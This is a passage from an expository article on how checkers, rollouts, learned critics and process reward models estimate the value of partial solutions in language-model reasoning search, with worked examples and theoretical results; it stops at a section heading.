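# Checker feedback, learned critics and process reward models as value estimates in reasoning search

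## Scoring a solution before it is finished

Large language models solve long problems in mathematics, programming and formal logic by writing out intermediate steps before they give an answer. An early mistake can spoil everything after it, so researchers often have a model make many attempts and then choose among them. They can choose once the attempts are complete, or they can search, which in this field means dropping weak attempts partway through and using the saved computation to continue strong ones. Search requires a score for each unfinished solution, which can come from a program that marks many completions of it or from a trained model that predicts the score from the text alone.

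### The tree and the checker

The *policy* is the language model that writes the solution, treated as a probability distribution over next steps. A *prefix* is the problem plus the part of the solution written so far. Steps are usually lines of text. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) and *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) both split solutions at newlines. Each prefix has many possible next steps, so the possible solutions form a tree with the problem at the root and finished solutions at the tips. In reinforcement learning (training by reward), the prefix is called the state and the next step is called the action. The chosen step fully determines the new state, which is the old text with the step appended. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can therefore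 return to any prefix by feeding its text back to the model, a useful kind of reset that few other reinforcement-learning environments allow.

A finished solution receives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and every step before the last receives 0. The *checker*, a program that accepts or rejects solutions by fixed rules, decides whether a solution passes. A trained model does not count as a checker. In mathematics, the checker usually does answer matching, which compares the final answer with a known one. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, an exact string comparison is enough because every answer is an integer. For code, the checker runs the program on unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. For formal proofs, the checker is a proof assistant such as Lean, which confirms that each inference follows from the axioms and earlier results.

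These checkers differ in strictness. Answer matching ignores the reasoning, so a wrong derivation that reaches the right answer earns full reward. Unit tests check a program only on the inputs they include. Even a proof assistant, which can reject an invalid step in the middle of a proof, does not show whether a valid partial proof will lead to a complete one.

### Value and advantage

The *value* of a prefix $s$ is the probability that the current policy $\pi$, continuing from $s$, ends in a solution the checker accepts. With $R$ for the final reward,

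$$V^{\pi}(s) = \Pr(R = 1 \mid s, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid s].$$

Reinforcement learning defines value as the expected sum of future rewards. If the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, with no discount for delay, the value is the probability of success.

A *rollout* is one completion of a prefix, sampled from the policy to its end. If the policy writes $K$ rollouts from $s$ and the checker gives them rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, the *rollout estimate* of the value is the share that pass:

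$$\hat{V}_K(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k.$$

Six passes out of eight give an estimate of 0.75. The estimate is right on average for any $K$, but it is noisy when $K$ is small, and using a large $K$ takes a lot of compute.

*Advantage* measures how much a step changes the value, compared with what the policy does on average. Writing $s \oplus a$ for the prefix $s$ with step $a$ appended,

$$A^{\pi}(s, a) = V^{\pi}(s \oplus a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

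After the last step, the reward replaces the first term. The advantage compares a step with the average because $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the mean of $V^{\pi}(s \oplus a)$ over the steps the policy might write next. The advantages along a complete solution add up to the final reward minus the value of the problem before any steps are written. If a policy solves a problem 40% of the time, the advantages add up to +0.6 in a successful attempt and −0.4 in a failed one.

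Steps contribute very unevenly to a solution's success. On a subset of MATH, a set of competition problems, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps changed the chance of success little or not at all. In one of their sample solutions, a single step raised the policy's success rate to 100%, and it stayed there for the remaining steps.

Value and advantage can rank steps differently. Setlur and colleagues give the example of a search that holds two prefixes. The policy extends the more promising prefix with a step that lowers its chance of success by 0.05, and the weaker one with a step that raises its chance by 0.20. Ranking by value keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one. The higher-value prefix would still be the better choice if the policy had to finish right away. The objection to ranking by value applies when many steps remain, because the weaker prefix may keep improving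 and overtake the other.

### Three questions behind one score

A score on an unfinished solution can measure three different things. It can estimate value, meaning whether this policy will succeed from here. It can judge correctness, meaning whether this step is right. Or it can estimate what might be called solvability, meaning whether any continuation could succeed, however unlikely this policy is to write it. Researchers often merge these, and a small example shows how much they can differ.

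The answer to 99² − 98² is 197. In this invented example, a policy solves the problem 60% of the time and starts its solution in one of four equally likely ways.

| Opening step | Correct? | Value after it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| This equals (99 − 98)(99 + 98). | yes | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| We need the square of 99 minus the square of 98. | yes | 0.60 | 0 |
| 99² is the sum of the first 99 odd numbers. | yes | 0.20 | −0.40 |
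| 99² = 9701. | no | 0.70 | +0.10 |

Restating the problem is correct but makes no progress. The remark about odd numbers is also correct, and a good mathematician could finish from it in one line: 98² is the sum of the first 98 odd numbers, so the difference is the 99th, which is 197. This policy usually starts adding up the list instead and loses count. The last opening is false, since 99² is 9801. But the policy tends to recompute a square before using it, so it usually corrects the error and then subtracts correctly. The false opening therefore has a higher value than the policy's average opening. It would rank last by correctness but second by value. A stronger policy would change the values but not the correctness of each step.

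All four openings are solvable, even the false one, because later steps in a written solution can always correct earlier ones. Dead ends appear when a task doesn't allow steps to be undone. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, the step 3 − 2 = 1 is correct arithmetic, but its value is zero under every policy because it leaves 1, 1 and 4, which can't be combined to make 24.

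How much this merging matters therefore depends on the task. Yu and colleagues labelled steps twice, once for logical correctness alone and once for correctness plus a contribution to the right answer. The two sets of labels agreed on 56.9% of steps in the Game of 24 and on 98.6% in GSM8K. A scorer trained on correctness alone failed to guide search in the Game of 24 but did about as well as a value-based scorer on GSM8K. The GSM8K figure is uncertain because GPT-4 supplied those labels, and it agreed with human annotators only 86 or 87% of the time on a sample of 116 solutions. The 1.4-point gap between the two sets of labels is well within that error, but the error is much too small to explain the difference between the two tasks.

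Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that correctness and value should be kept separate. A model that completes a solution may reach the right answer from a wrong step, or a wrong answer from a right step, so rollouts are a poor test of whether the step is correct. *SCAN* (2025) likewise argues that a scorer trained on rollout labels learns how likely the model that wrote the rollouts is to succeed. Setlur and colleagues doubt that correctness is the right target, since a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer. The disagreement is mostly about purpose, because locating errors requires judging correctness, while guiding a search to an accepted answer requires estimating value.

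In reasoning search, "value" often means solvability, which is whether a partial solution can still lead to a correct one. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), for example, defines the value of a prefix as 1 if any continuation leads to a rewarded solution. Game-playing research has long distinguished a position's outcome under perfect play, which corresponds to solvability, from its outcome under a given policy. The AlphaGo paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), estimates the second because the first is infeasible to compute.

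Rollouts can also approximate solvability. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two common ways of turning $K$ rollouts into a label. "Soft" estimation takes the share that succeed, which is the rollout estimate. "Hard" estimation gives 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. For a prefix of value $V$, the hard label is 1 with probability $1 - (1 - V)^K$. With eight rollouts, the odd-numbers opening, which has a value of 0.20, would get a hard label of 1 about 83% of the time. A solvable prefix with a value of 0.01 would get a 0 about 92% of the time. So the hard label measures solvability only for prefixes that this policy finishes correctly fairly often.

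### Where scores come from

Rollouts marked by a checker estimate value directly and need no extra training. However, they require $K$ completions for every prefix and a checker that works during the search. Unit tests and proof assistants often do, but answer matching does not, because the answer to a new problem is unknown. In mathematics, checked rollouts are therefore mostly used for training on problems with known answers. On new problems, the search uses a *learned scorer*, a model that reads a prefix and returns a number in a single pass. There are three main kinds.

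A *critic*, also known as a value network or value model, predicts the value of a prefix under a particular policy. It is usually used in *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that makes steps with positive advantage more likely and steps with negative advantage less likely, while limiting the size of each update. PPO normally trains the critic alongside the policy. In the standard set-up, as Kazemnejad and colleagues describe it, the critic starts as a copy of the initial policy, with an output layer that gives one number instead of next-word probabilities. It learns to predict the final rewards of the policy's own solutions, so its target changes as the policy changes. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) removes the critic. It samples several solutions to the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average. That average estimates only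 the value of the problem before any steps are taken, so all the steps of a solution receive the same credit.

A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each reasoning step, usually for correctness. Its labels may come from people, from another language model acting as judge, or from rollouts. A PRM trained on rollout labels is closer to a critic for the model that generated the rollouts, despite its name. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that the literature often uses "reward model" and "value model" interchangeably.

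An *outcome value model* (OVM) learns from final outcomes to predict whether a prefix will lead to a correct answer, and its job is to guide search. Yu and colleagues sample 100 solutions to each training question, mark the final answers, and copy each mark onto every prefix of its solution. A single label of this kind is crude, since a fine opening gets a 0 whenever the policy blunders later. The labels become informative in bulk. Training minimizes the squared error between score and label, and the number with the smallest squared error against a set of labels is their mean. The best possible score for a prefix $x$ is therefore

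$$f(x) = \frac{\text{accepted sampled solutions that pass through } x}{\text{all sampled solutions that pass through } x},$$

which is a rollout estimate for $x$. The derivation assumes that the model reaches this optimum at every prefix. Long prefixes rarely occur twice in a sample, so in practice the model has to generalize from similar text, and the proof gives no assurance about how well it will. The attraction is the price of the labels. For GSM8K the method needed 7,473 known answers, where labelling every step would have taken about 2.6 million annotations.

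In this literature, "verifier" can mean either a checker or a trained model. Setlur and colleagues use it in one paper for both trained reward models and the pattern-matching rule that compares final answers. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) uses it in its title for a model that predicts value. The distinction matters because a checker's errors follow from rules that anyone can read, while a trained model can give a high score to a bad solution for reasons that nobody has written down.

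### How search procedures use the scores

*Repeated sampling* draws many complete solutions independently, without scoring any prefixes. It is naturally measured by *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution is correct (many papers write pass@N). If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 50 samples contain a correct solution with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. That solution still has to be identified, which a checker can do. Where there is no checker, a common substitute is a majority vote over the final answers.

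*Best-of-N* samples N complete solutions and returns the one that a scorer rates highest. Its accuracy can't exceed coverage, because the scorer can only choose among solutions the policy has written. With a PRM, the step scores have to be combined into one number. Zhang and colleagues multiply them, and Cinquin and colleagues also tried using the lowest score or the last one. When the scores are multiplied, a low score for an intermediate step can keep a solution from being chosen, but it doesn't stop the policy from finishing that solution.

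*Beam search* keeps only the few best-scored prefixes after each step and extends those. With 20 candidates per step and 5 prefixes kept, it generates 4 continuations of each prefix, scores all 20, keeps the best 5, and repeats until the solutions are complete. It relies on scores of unfinished solutions at least as heavily as any other common procedure, because it permanently discards a prefix that falls outside the best 5 at one step, even if the scorer would have rated it highly two steps later.

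*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) grows a tree of prefixes by repeated simulation, balancing high estimated value against little-visited branches. Each simulation walks down the tree from the root, adds a new prefix at the bottom, obtains a score for it, and folds that score into the running average of every step along the path. On the way down, the search chooses at each prefix $s$ the step $a$ with the largest sum of average value and exploration bonus. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the rule in the form that AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, used:

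$$Q(s,a) + c \, P(s,a) \, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average score of the simulations that went through step $a$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of those simulations, $P(s,a)$ is the probability the policy assigns to that step, and $c$ sets the weight of exploration. Suppose $c = 1$ and a prefix has two possible steps, each with probability 0.5. One averages 0.60 over 12 visits and the other 0.50 over 4. The totals are about 0.75 and 0.90, so the next simulation takes the step with the lower average because it has fewer visits.

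How much MCTS relies on scores of partial solutions depends on its design. The version that Cinquin and colleagues tested runs each new prefix to its end and has the PRM score the finished solution, so the search uses no direct scores of partial solutions. Other versions score the new prefix directly, so most of the values in the tree are predictions. Even then, the exploration bonus can return the search to a branch whose early scores were too low, which beam search cannot do.

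### The precedent in Go

The hope that a learned scorer could replace rollouts comes from board games. AlphaGo scored each new position in its tree by mixing a value network's prediction with the result of one fast rollout. Silver and colleagues found that an equal mix won at least 95% of games against versions with other mixes, including either source alone. They also found that one evaluation by the network was nearly as accurate as rollouts from their strongest policy and used 15,000 times less computation. When first trained on positions from complete games, the network memorized the outcomes, and the team fixed this by using 30 million positions, each from a separate game. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped the rollouts in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, and their program, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by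 100 games to 0. Later that year Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the approach to chess and shogi, under the name AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Language-model researchers then tried to copy it, with prefixes in place of board positions, and *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many systems that resulted. The analogy is imperfect because a program can list all of the legal moves in a Go position, about 250, whereas the next line of a mathematical argument could be almost any sentence. The search therefore considers only the steps that the policy happens to sample.

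## What theory says about cost, noise and accumulated error

AlphaGo's fast rollouts took little compute, but a rollout from a half-written derivation requires a large language model to generate a long continuation. We can calculate how much this changes the tradeoff between rollouts and learned scorers with simple arithmetic.

### The price of a rollout estimate

For a prefix of value $p$, the rollout estimate is right on average, and its variance with $K$ independent rollouts is

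$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{V}_K) = \frac{p(1-p)}{K}.$$

With $K$ rollouts from a prefix whose true success rate is $p$, the estimate's standard deviation, or typical error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. At $p = 0.5$ it is about 0.17 with nine rollouts and 0.03 with 256. For training, any $K$ will do in principle. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that even one rollout per prefix gives policy updates that are right on average, and a larger $K$ only makes each update less variable. Training can average over many updates, but a search has to act on each estimate as it comes.

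Suppose a search must choose between a prefix worth 0.50 and one worth 0.55, and it estimates each value independently from $K$ rollouts. The difference between the two estimates has a variance of about $0.5/K$, so each prefix needs about 800 rollouts for the gap of 0.05 to equal two standard deviations.

Every rollout also has to run to the end of the solution. If a solution has $n$ steps of $L$ tokens, and the policy writes $K$ rollouts after every step but the last, the rollouts take

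$$K L \, \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. With nine rollouts and ten steps of 200 tokens, that is 81,000 tokens to score a solution of 2,000. The total grows with the square of the number of steps, so twenty steps take 342,000 tokens for a solution of 4,000. Kazemnejad and colleagues give 5,000 tokens a second as the top speed of a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 graphics processor. At that speed the 81,000 tokens take 16 seconds. With 800 rollouts per prefix the same ten-step solution takes 24 minutes, and a beam search with 20 candidates per step multiplies the bill by 20.

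Hard problems require more rollouts for the same relative accuracy because their values are small. To reduce the estimate's standard deviation to half the value of a prefix, a search needs about 16 rollouts when the value is 0.2 and about 400 when it is 0.01. Several of the theorems below measure a scorer's error as a ratio to the true value. By that measure, rollouts are least accurate on hard problems, where guidance is most needed.

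### An error that more sampling leaves in place

A learned scorer returns the same number $f(s)$ every time it scores a prefix $s$. Its error $b(s) = f(s) - V(s)$ may come from too little training data, noise in the 0-or-1 training outcomes, a value too complex to compute in one pass, or a policy that has changed since training. More computation during the search does not remove any of these causes.

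The variance of an estimate from $K$ rollouts equals the squared error of a scorer that is off by $b$ when $p(1-p)/K = b^2$. At $p = 0.5$, a scorer that is off by 0.1 has the same squared error as 25 rollouts, and one that is off by 0.05 matches 100. A mediocre scorer can therefore be worth using in place of many rollouts. This comparison is rough, because a search depends more on the order of the candidates than on their values. A scorer that adds 0.2 to everything still ranks perfectly, while one that adds 0.2 only to confident-sounding steps may rank badly despite its smaller average error. The noise in rollouts is also independent from prefix to prefix, whereas a learned scorer tends to repeat its error on similar text, so it can overrate many similar weak prefixes at once.

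### Many selections in a row

A prefix is viable if the policy still has a fair chance of finishing it correctly. If each selection keeps a viable prefix with probability 0.95, twenty selections keep one with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. After a hundred selections, the probability is below 0.01. Keeping a viable prefix through twenty selections with probability 0.9 would require each selection to keep one with probability about 0.995.

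This calculation assumes the scorer's mistakes are independent. If it went wrong at every step on the same 5% of problems and never on the others, 95% of searches would survive however long they ran. Real scorers presumably fall between these two cases. Later steps in a written solution can also correct an earlier error, and a wider beam helps to the extent that its prefixes fail for different reasons.

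### The best of many noisy scores

Selecting the highest-scoring prefix also biases its score upward. Suppose 20 prefixes all have a value of 0.5 and each is scored with nine rollouts. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the 20 averages about 0.80, because the search picks the prefix with the luckiest rollouts. Nine fresh rollouts from that prefix would average 0.5 and reveal the overestimate, but rerunning a learned scorer on it doesn't provide this kind of check.

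Rare, large errors do the most damage. In another invented example, one in five possible next steps is good, with a value of 0.8, and the rest have a value of 0.2. The scorer rates every step correctly, except that it gives 0.9 to one in twenty of the weak steps, so its average error is below 0.03. The search samples some candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Average value of the winner | Chance that the winner is overrated |
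|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 15% |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 28% |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 48% |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 93% |

As candidates are added, the winner's score keeps rising, but its true value rises at first and then collapses. With 64 candidates, the search does worse than if it had taken the first step the policy wrote. If overrated steps were rarer, the collapse would still happen, but only with more candidates. It depends on the overrated steps scoring above the good ones. If they scored 0.7 instead of 0.9, they would lose to any good candidate in the sample.

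### What a perfect scorer would buy

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, worked out how much a search gains from a scorer that makes no mistakes. The scorer outputs yes or no for whether a prefix can still lead to a solution, not an estimate of the prefix's value. They measure the search's efficiency by the number of tokens it draws from the policy.

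In the simplest example, the policy writes $D$ random binary digits and the checker accepts only the string of all zeros. On average, sampling complete strings takes $2^D D$ tokens. A search with the ideal scorer redraws each digit until the scorer accepts it, which averages two draws per digit, or $2D$ tokens in total. For 20 digits, that is 40 tokens instead of about 21 million.

They also prove that some tasks are hard for any method without such a scorer. One proof uses the knapsack problem, in which one must choose numbers from a list that add up to a target. Each binary string represents a choice of numbers, and the checker only has to add them. A fast method of generating accepted strings would solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists. The ideal scorer makes the task easy only because it already solves the knapsack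 problem, since scoring the empty prefix requires determining whether any choice of numbers reaches the target.

In a second proof, the difficulty comes from the policy. The policy writes $D - 1$ random binary digits and then a last digit that makes the number of ones odd, except after one secret prefix, where it makes the number even. The checker accepts only strings with an even number of ones. Other prefixes contain no information about the secret one, so the search has to try them one by one, and the number of attempts grows like $2^{D-1}$. A scorer based only on the checker's rule would be useless here, since any unfinished string could still end up with an even number of ones. The search needs a scorer that reflects what this policy will write, as value does.

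Written mathematics also departs from these assumptions because almost every prefix is solvable. An ideal scorer would approve nearly all of them and so would not guide the search. Botta and colleagues also expect a trained scorer to be less accurate on prefixes unlike its training data.

Even where a yes-or-no answer is enough to find a solution, it skews how often the search finds each one. Suppose a policy writes two random bits and the checker accepts 00, 01 and 10. An ideal yes-or-no scorer approves either first bit, since both can lead to a solution. Half of all searches then start with 1 and must end in 10, so 10 appears half the time instead of a third. Using true values corrects this. The value is 1 after a first 0 and ½ after a first 1, so a search that weights the first bit by these values starts with 0 two thirds of the time and produces all three strings equally often.

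### How small errors grow

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) starts from this weighting rule, in which the search picks each next step $a$ with probability proportional to $\pi(a \mid s)\,V(s \oplus a)$. If the values are exact, the search draws accepted solutions in exactly the proportions in which the policy would write them, which preserves the policy's variety. This is a stricter goal than finding one accepted solution. The paper examines what happens when a learned score $\hat{V}$ replaces $V$.

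In the first example, a policy writes $H$ letters, choosing *a*, *b* or *c* at random, and a checker rejects any string containing *c*. The scorer is exact except that it overrates prefixes ending in *a* by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the search picks the letter *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 400 letters, this adds about ten *a*'s, which is one standard deviation of the number of *a*'s under the correct distribution. Over 10,000 letters, it adds 238, nearly five standard deviations, and the search's output distribution hardly overlaps with the correct one. In general, the distance between the two distributions grows at least like $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it reaches a constant.

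In their second example, the scorer is right but one step late, so it gives each prefix the true value of the prefix one step shorter. All candidates for the next step then get the same score, and the search follows the policy.

Rohatgi and colleagues call such failures catastrophic, which is accurate when the goal is sampling. For a mathematics problem with one right answer, the two examples differ greatly, because every string the search produces in the first still passes the checker and only the distribution over strings is wrong, while in the second the search gets no benefit from the scorer's information.

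Errors accumulate in this way because scores influence the search at every step. A method that scores only finished solutions avoids this accumulation. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) considers a sampler that weights whole solutions by their scores raised to a power $\alpha$. If the logarithm of each score is off by at most $\delta$, as the paper assumes, each solution's weight is off by a factor of at most $e^{\alpha\delta}$, however many steps the solution has. However, the policy must finish every solution, including hopeless ones.

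### Backtracking as a repair

A search that can backtrack can still use a late score. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a random walk on the tree of prefixes that sometimes deletes the last step. From a prefix $s$, the walk moves to an extension $s \oplus a$ with weight $\pi(a \mid s)\,\hat{V}(s \oplus a)$ and back to the parent with weight $\hat{V}(s)$. At each turn it also stays put with probability one half, which lets its distribution converge. If all of a prefix's extensions have low estimated values, the forward weights are low and the walk tends to move back to the parent.

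The proof uses the fact that a random walk on a network, if it chooses among links in proportion to their weights, visits each position in the long run in proportion to the total weight of its links. In VGB, the link between a prefix and its parent has a weight equal to the probability that the policy writes the prefix, times the prefix's score. A finished solution has only one link, and the checker's verdict replaces the learned score in its weight. In the long run, the walk therefore visits accepted solutions in proportion to the policy's probability of writing them. Wrong scores for unfinished solutions change how long the walk takes to settle, but not these proportions.

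If every score is within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the true value, the walk converges after roughly $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ moves, ignoring logarithms, where $H$ is the number of steps in a full solution. The walk may then be at an unfinished prefix, so the search may have to repeat it on the order of $H$ times. A variant that stays longer at finished solutions reduces the total to about $H^2$. Up to an unknown constant factor, that is hundreds of moves for 20 lines of mathematics and millions for 2,000 single tokens.

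The guarantee assumes a working checker during the search, which a new mathematics problem lacks. For that case, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result, which requires the ratios between scores and values to be close to 1 only on average over accepted solutions. It guarantees that most accepted solutions remain reasonably likely, with computation that grows like $H^5$. Their experiments with language models covered strings of brackets, short Python tests and sentences without the letter e. On the Python tests, written by a model with half a billion parameters, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than sampling without backtracking (an error of 70 against 92) and did about equally well on two other measures. They report that the benefits mostly required extra computation.

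In one of their examples, beam search fails even with exact values, because it discards a branch that contains rare excellent solutions in favour of one where every solution earns a small reward. That example depends on graded rewards. If the checker gives only 0 or 1, the values are exact and the search considers every next step, even a beam of one prefix succeeds on any solvable problem. The value of a prefix is the average over its next steps, so the best next step has at least the same value as the prefix, and a finished solution with a value above 0 must have a value of 1. With such a checker, then, the theoretical risks are scorer errors and good steps that the policy never sampled.

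### Which errors a search can tolerate

The assumption that scores stay within a fixed ratio of the true values is demanding. Where the value is 0, the score must be exactly 0, so the scorer has to recognize every dead end. It also has to distinguish values of 0.001 and 0.01, a difference that barely affects the squared error in ordinary training.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that several weaker assumptions, closer to what training achieves, are not enough. In one example, the checker accepts a single secret string of $H$ binary digits, and the scorer returns 0 for the first half of the string and exact values after that. With 40 digits, the scorer's error never exceeds one in a million, but a search gets no signal until it guesses the first 21 digits correctly, one possibility among about two million. A small average error on the policy's own samples is also not enough. Accepted solutions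 to a hard problem are rare among those samples, so a scorer can misjudge nearly all of them and still have a small average error.

Two papers from 2026 extend the analysis to sequential Monte Carlo, a randomized relative of beam search. It keeps $N$ prefixes, extends each by one step, and then redraws the set at random, favouring prefixes whose scores have just risen. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure a scorer by its internal consistency. The Bellman error $\varepsilon$ measures by what factor a prefix's score can differ from the policy-weighted average score of its next steps, and it is 0 for true values. Zhu and Lu prove that, in the worst case, any method needs computation that grows at least like $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$ over $T$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that factor is about 7 for 30 steps and about 190 million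 for 300. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, the exponential growth disappears and sequential Monte Carlo succeeds with a polynomial amount of computation.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not accumulate if the scores are the exact values for some other reward. This fits the letter example, where the scorer's bias toward the letter "a" made its scores inconsistent. Error accumulation is also a reason to score whole lines instead of single tokens, since fewer scored steps leave less room for errors to grow. Zhu and Lu's guarantees are loose. If scores at most double or halve in one step, with 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, their formula requires about 20,000 prefixes to come within 0.1 of the target distribution. The guarantees also require scores to change by a bounded factor at each step, so they do not cover a strict 0-or-1 checker, whose score can drop to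 0 in one step.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, replace the worst-case error with an average one and allow scores of 0. Their bound on the distance from the target distribution is

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\, C_{\text{act}}\,(C_{\chi^2}+1)}{N}},$$

where $C_{\text{act}}$ is the largest factor by which one step can raise the value and $C_{\chi^2}$ measures the scorer's error. The bound shrinks slowly as $N$ grows. Part of the cost comes from the random redrawing, and even a perfect scorer needs a number of prefixes that grows at least like $\sqrt{H}$. Golowich and colleagues describe a variant that removes this particular waste. They also prove a limit for every method that keeps a set of prefixes and never uses later scores to revise earlier choices. If scores can be off by a constant factor, the number of prefixes has to grow with the length of the solution,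 at least like $\log H / \log\log H$.

They then tested whether the theory predicts results. In an artificial task, where they could compute the true values, a more accurate scorer did give more accurate sampling. For ten problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, they made a PRM's scores more or less extreme and measured both its error and the accuracy of the search. Here, larger errors often came with higher accuracy. Their explanation is that extreme scores eliminate wrong prefixes more decisively but also eliminate some correct ones, which ruins the distribution but matters little when one correct answer is enough. Ten problems is a small sample, but the result supports the suspicion that theorems about sampling set a harder target than problem-solving requires, and that the error measures they use can favor a scorer that solves fewer problems.

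### Labels for outcomes and labels for steps

Theory also bears on how much a scorer can learn from final outcomes alone. Intuition suggests that step-by-step labels should be far more informative. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under a standard assumption the advantage is modest. In their set-up each step earns a reward, and the data show either every reward (process supervision) or only the total (outcome supervision). A learner with totals can fit a model of step rewards whose sums match them. For any new policy $\pi$, the error in predicting its average total is then at most of the order of

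$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}},$$

where $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of solutions in the data, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward models under consideration and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes any step from any state more often than the policy that produced the data.

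The proof limits how far errors on different steps can cancel in the data but stop cancelling under a new policy. Suppose several routes lead into a junction and several lead out. If the data contain every combination of a route in and a route out, and the errors cancel on all of them, then every route in must have the same error and every route out must have the opposite error. The totals therefore stay correct when a new policy combines these routes differently.

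In text, two different beginnings never lead to the same state, because a prefix contains its whole history. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for language models working token by token, coverage of steps therefore reduces to coverage of whole solutions, and Rohatgi and colleagues remark that the coefficient $C$ will typically be impractically large. If a new policy takes each of 20 steps twice as often as the old one did, $C$ is about a million, and the bound requires a million times as much data. The theorem is still true, but it guarantees little for the case that interests people most. Its step rewards also differ from human judgements of correctness. When the checker's verdict is the only reward, every step before the last earns 0, and the two kinds of data are identical.

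How outcome and process rewards compare depends on the assumptions. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that gather their own data and finds the two kinds of reward almost equivalent under a related coverage condition. It also constructs a setting in which a learner with outcome rewards needs exponentially more attempts than one with process rewards.

Jia and colleagues have a second result, which applies more directly to text. Using the advantages of any fixed policy as step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, because the advantages along a solution add up to its final reward minus the value of the problem before any steps are taken, which is the same for every solution. Using values instead can change the best policy. Suppose a grader gives partial credit, and one opening always leads to a reward of 0.6. Another can lead to 1, but the fixed policy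 gets there only 30% of the time and otherwise earns 0. Over three steps, the values along the first route add up to 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8, while those along the best version of the second add up to 0.3 + 0.3 + 1 = 1.6. Training on summed values would therefore select the first route, even though the second can earn a higher reward and has the larger summed advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that the loss from using values can be at least a third of the maximum reward.

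In practice, a learned scorer estimates the advantages, and its error enters the theoretical guarantee multiplied by another coverage coefficient. Training pushes the policy toward solutions that were rare in the scorer's data, where the scores can be wrong even if the scorer's average error is small.

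## Critics compared with repeated rollouts

The theorems above take a scorer's error as given, but researchers can measure a critic's error by comparing its predictions with estimates from many rollouts. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 did this on mathematics problems, and all found that ordinary critics poorly track how the chance of success changes within a solution.

### How a critic learns

A critic is a language model that outputs a single number instead of next-word probabilities. One pass over a finished response gives a prediction for every prefix of it, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes, so a critic costs very little next to rollouts. Let $v_t$ be the prediction for the prefix that ends just before token $t$, $T$ the number of tokens in the response, and $R$ the final reward. Training minimizes

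$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t - R)^2,$$

averaged over a batch of responses. Every token of a response therefore has the same target, just as in the training of outcome value models. The targets are again right on average, but long prefixes almost never recur, so the critic has to work out that average from similar text in other responses.

PPO turns the predictions into credit for each token with *generalized advantage estimation*, a weighted sum of the later changes in the prediction:

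$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^{l}\,(v_{t+l+1} - v_{t+l}), \qquad v_{T+1} = R.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, a token's credit is the change in the prediction across that token, $v_{t+1} - v_t$. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the credit is $R - v_t$. The main PPO runs in all four studies use $\lambda = 1$.

At that setting, the critic's errors do not bias the average update. The prediction $v_t$ is fixed before the policy picks token $t$, so an error in it shifts the credit of every possible token by the same amount. Because the tokens' probabilities must add up to 1, the effects of these equal shifts cancel on average, and the error only makes individual updates noisier. A PPO run can therefore succeed with a poor critic. With a lower $\lambda$, errors in later predictions enter the credit and do not cancel, which is why *Le Critique* (2026) advises against lowering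 it.

### A critic against 256 rollouts

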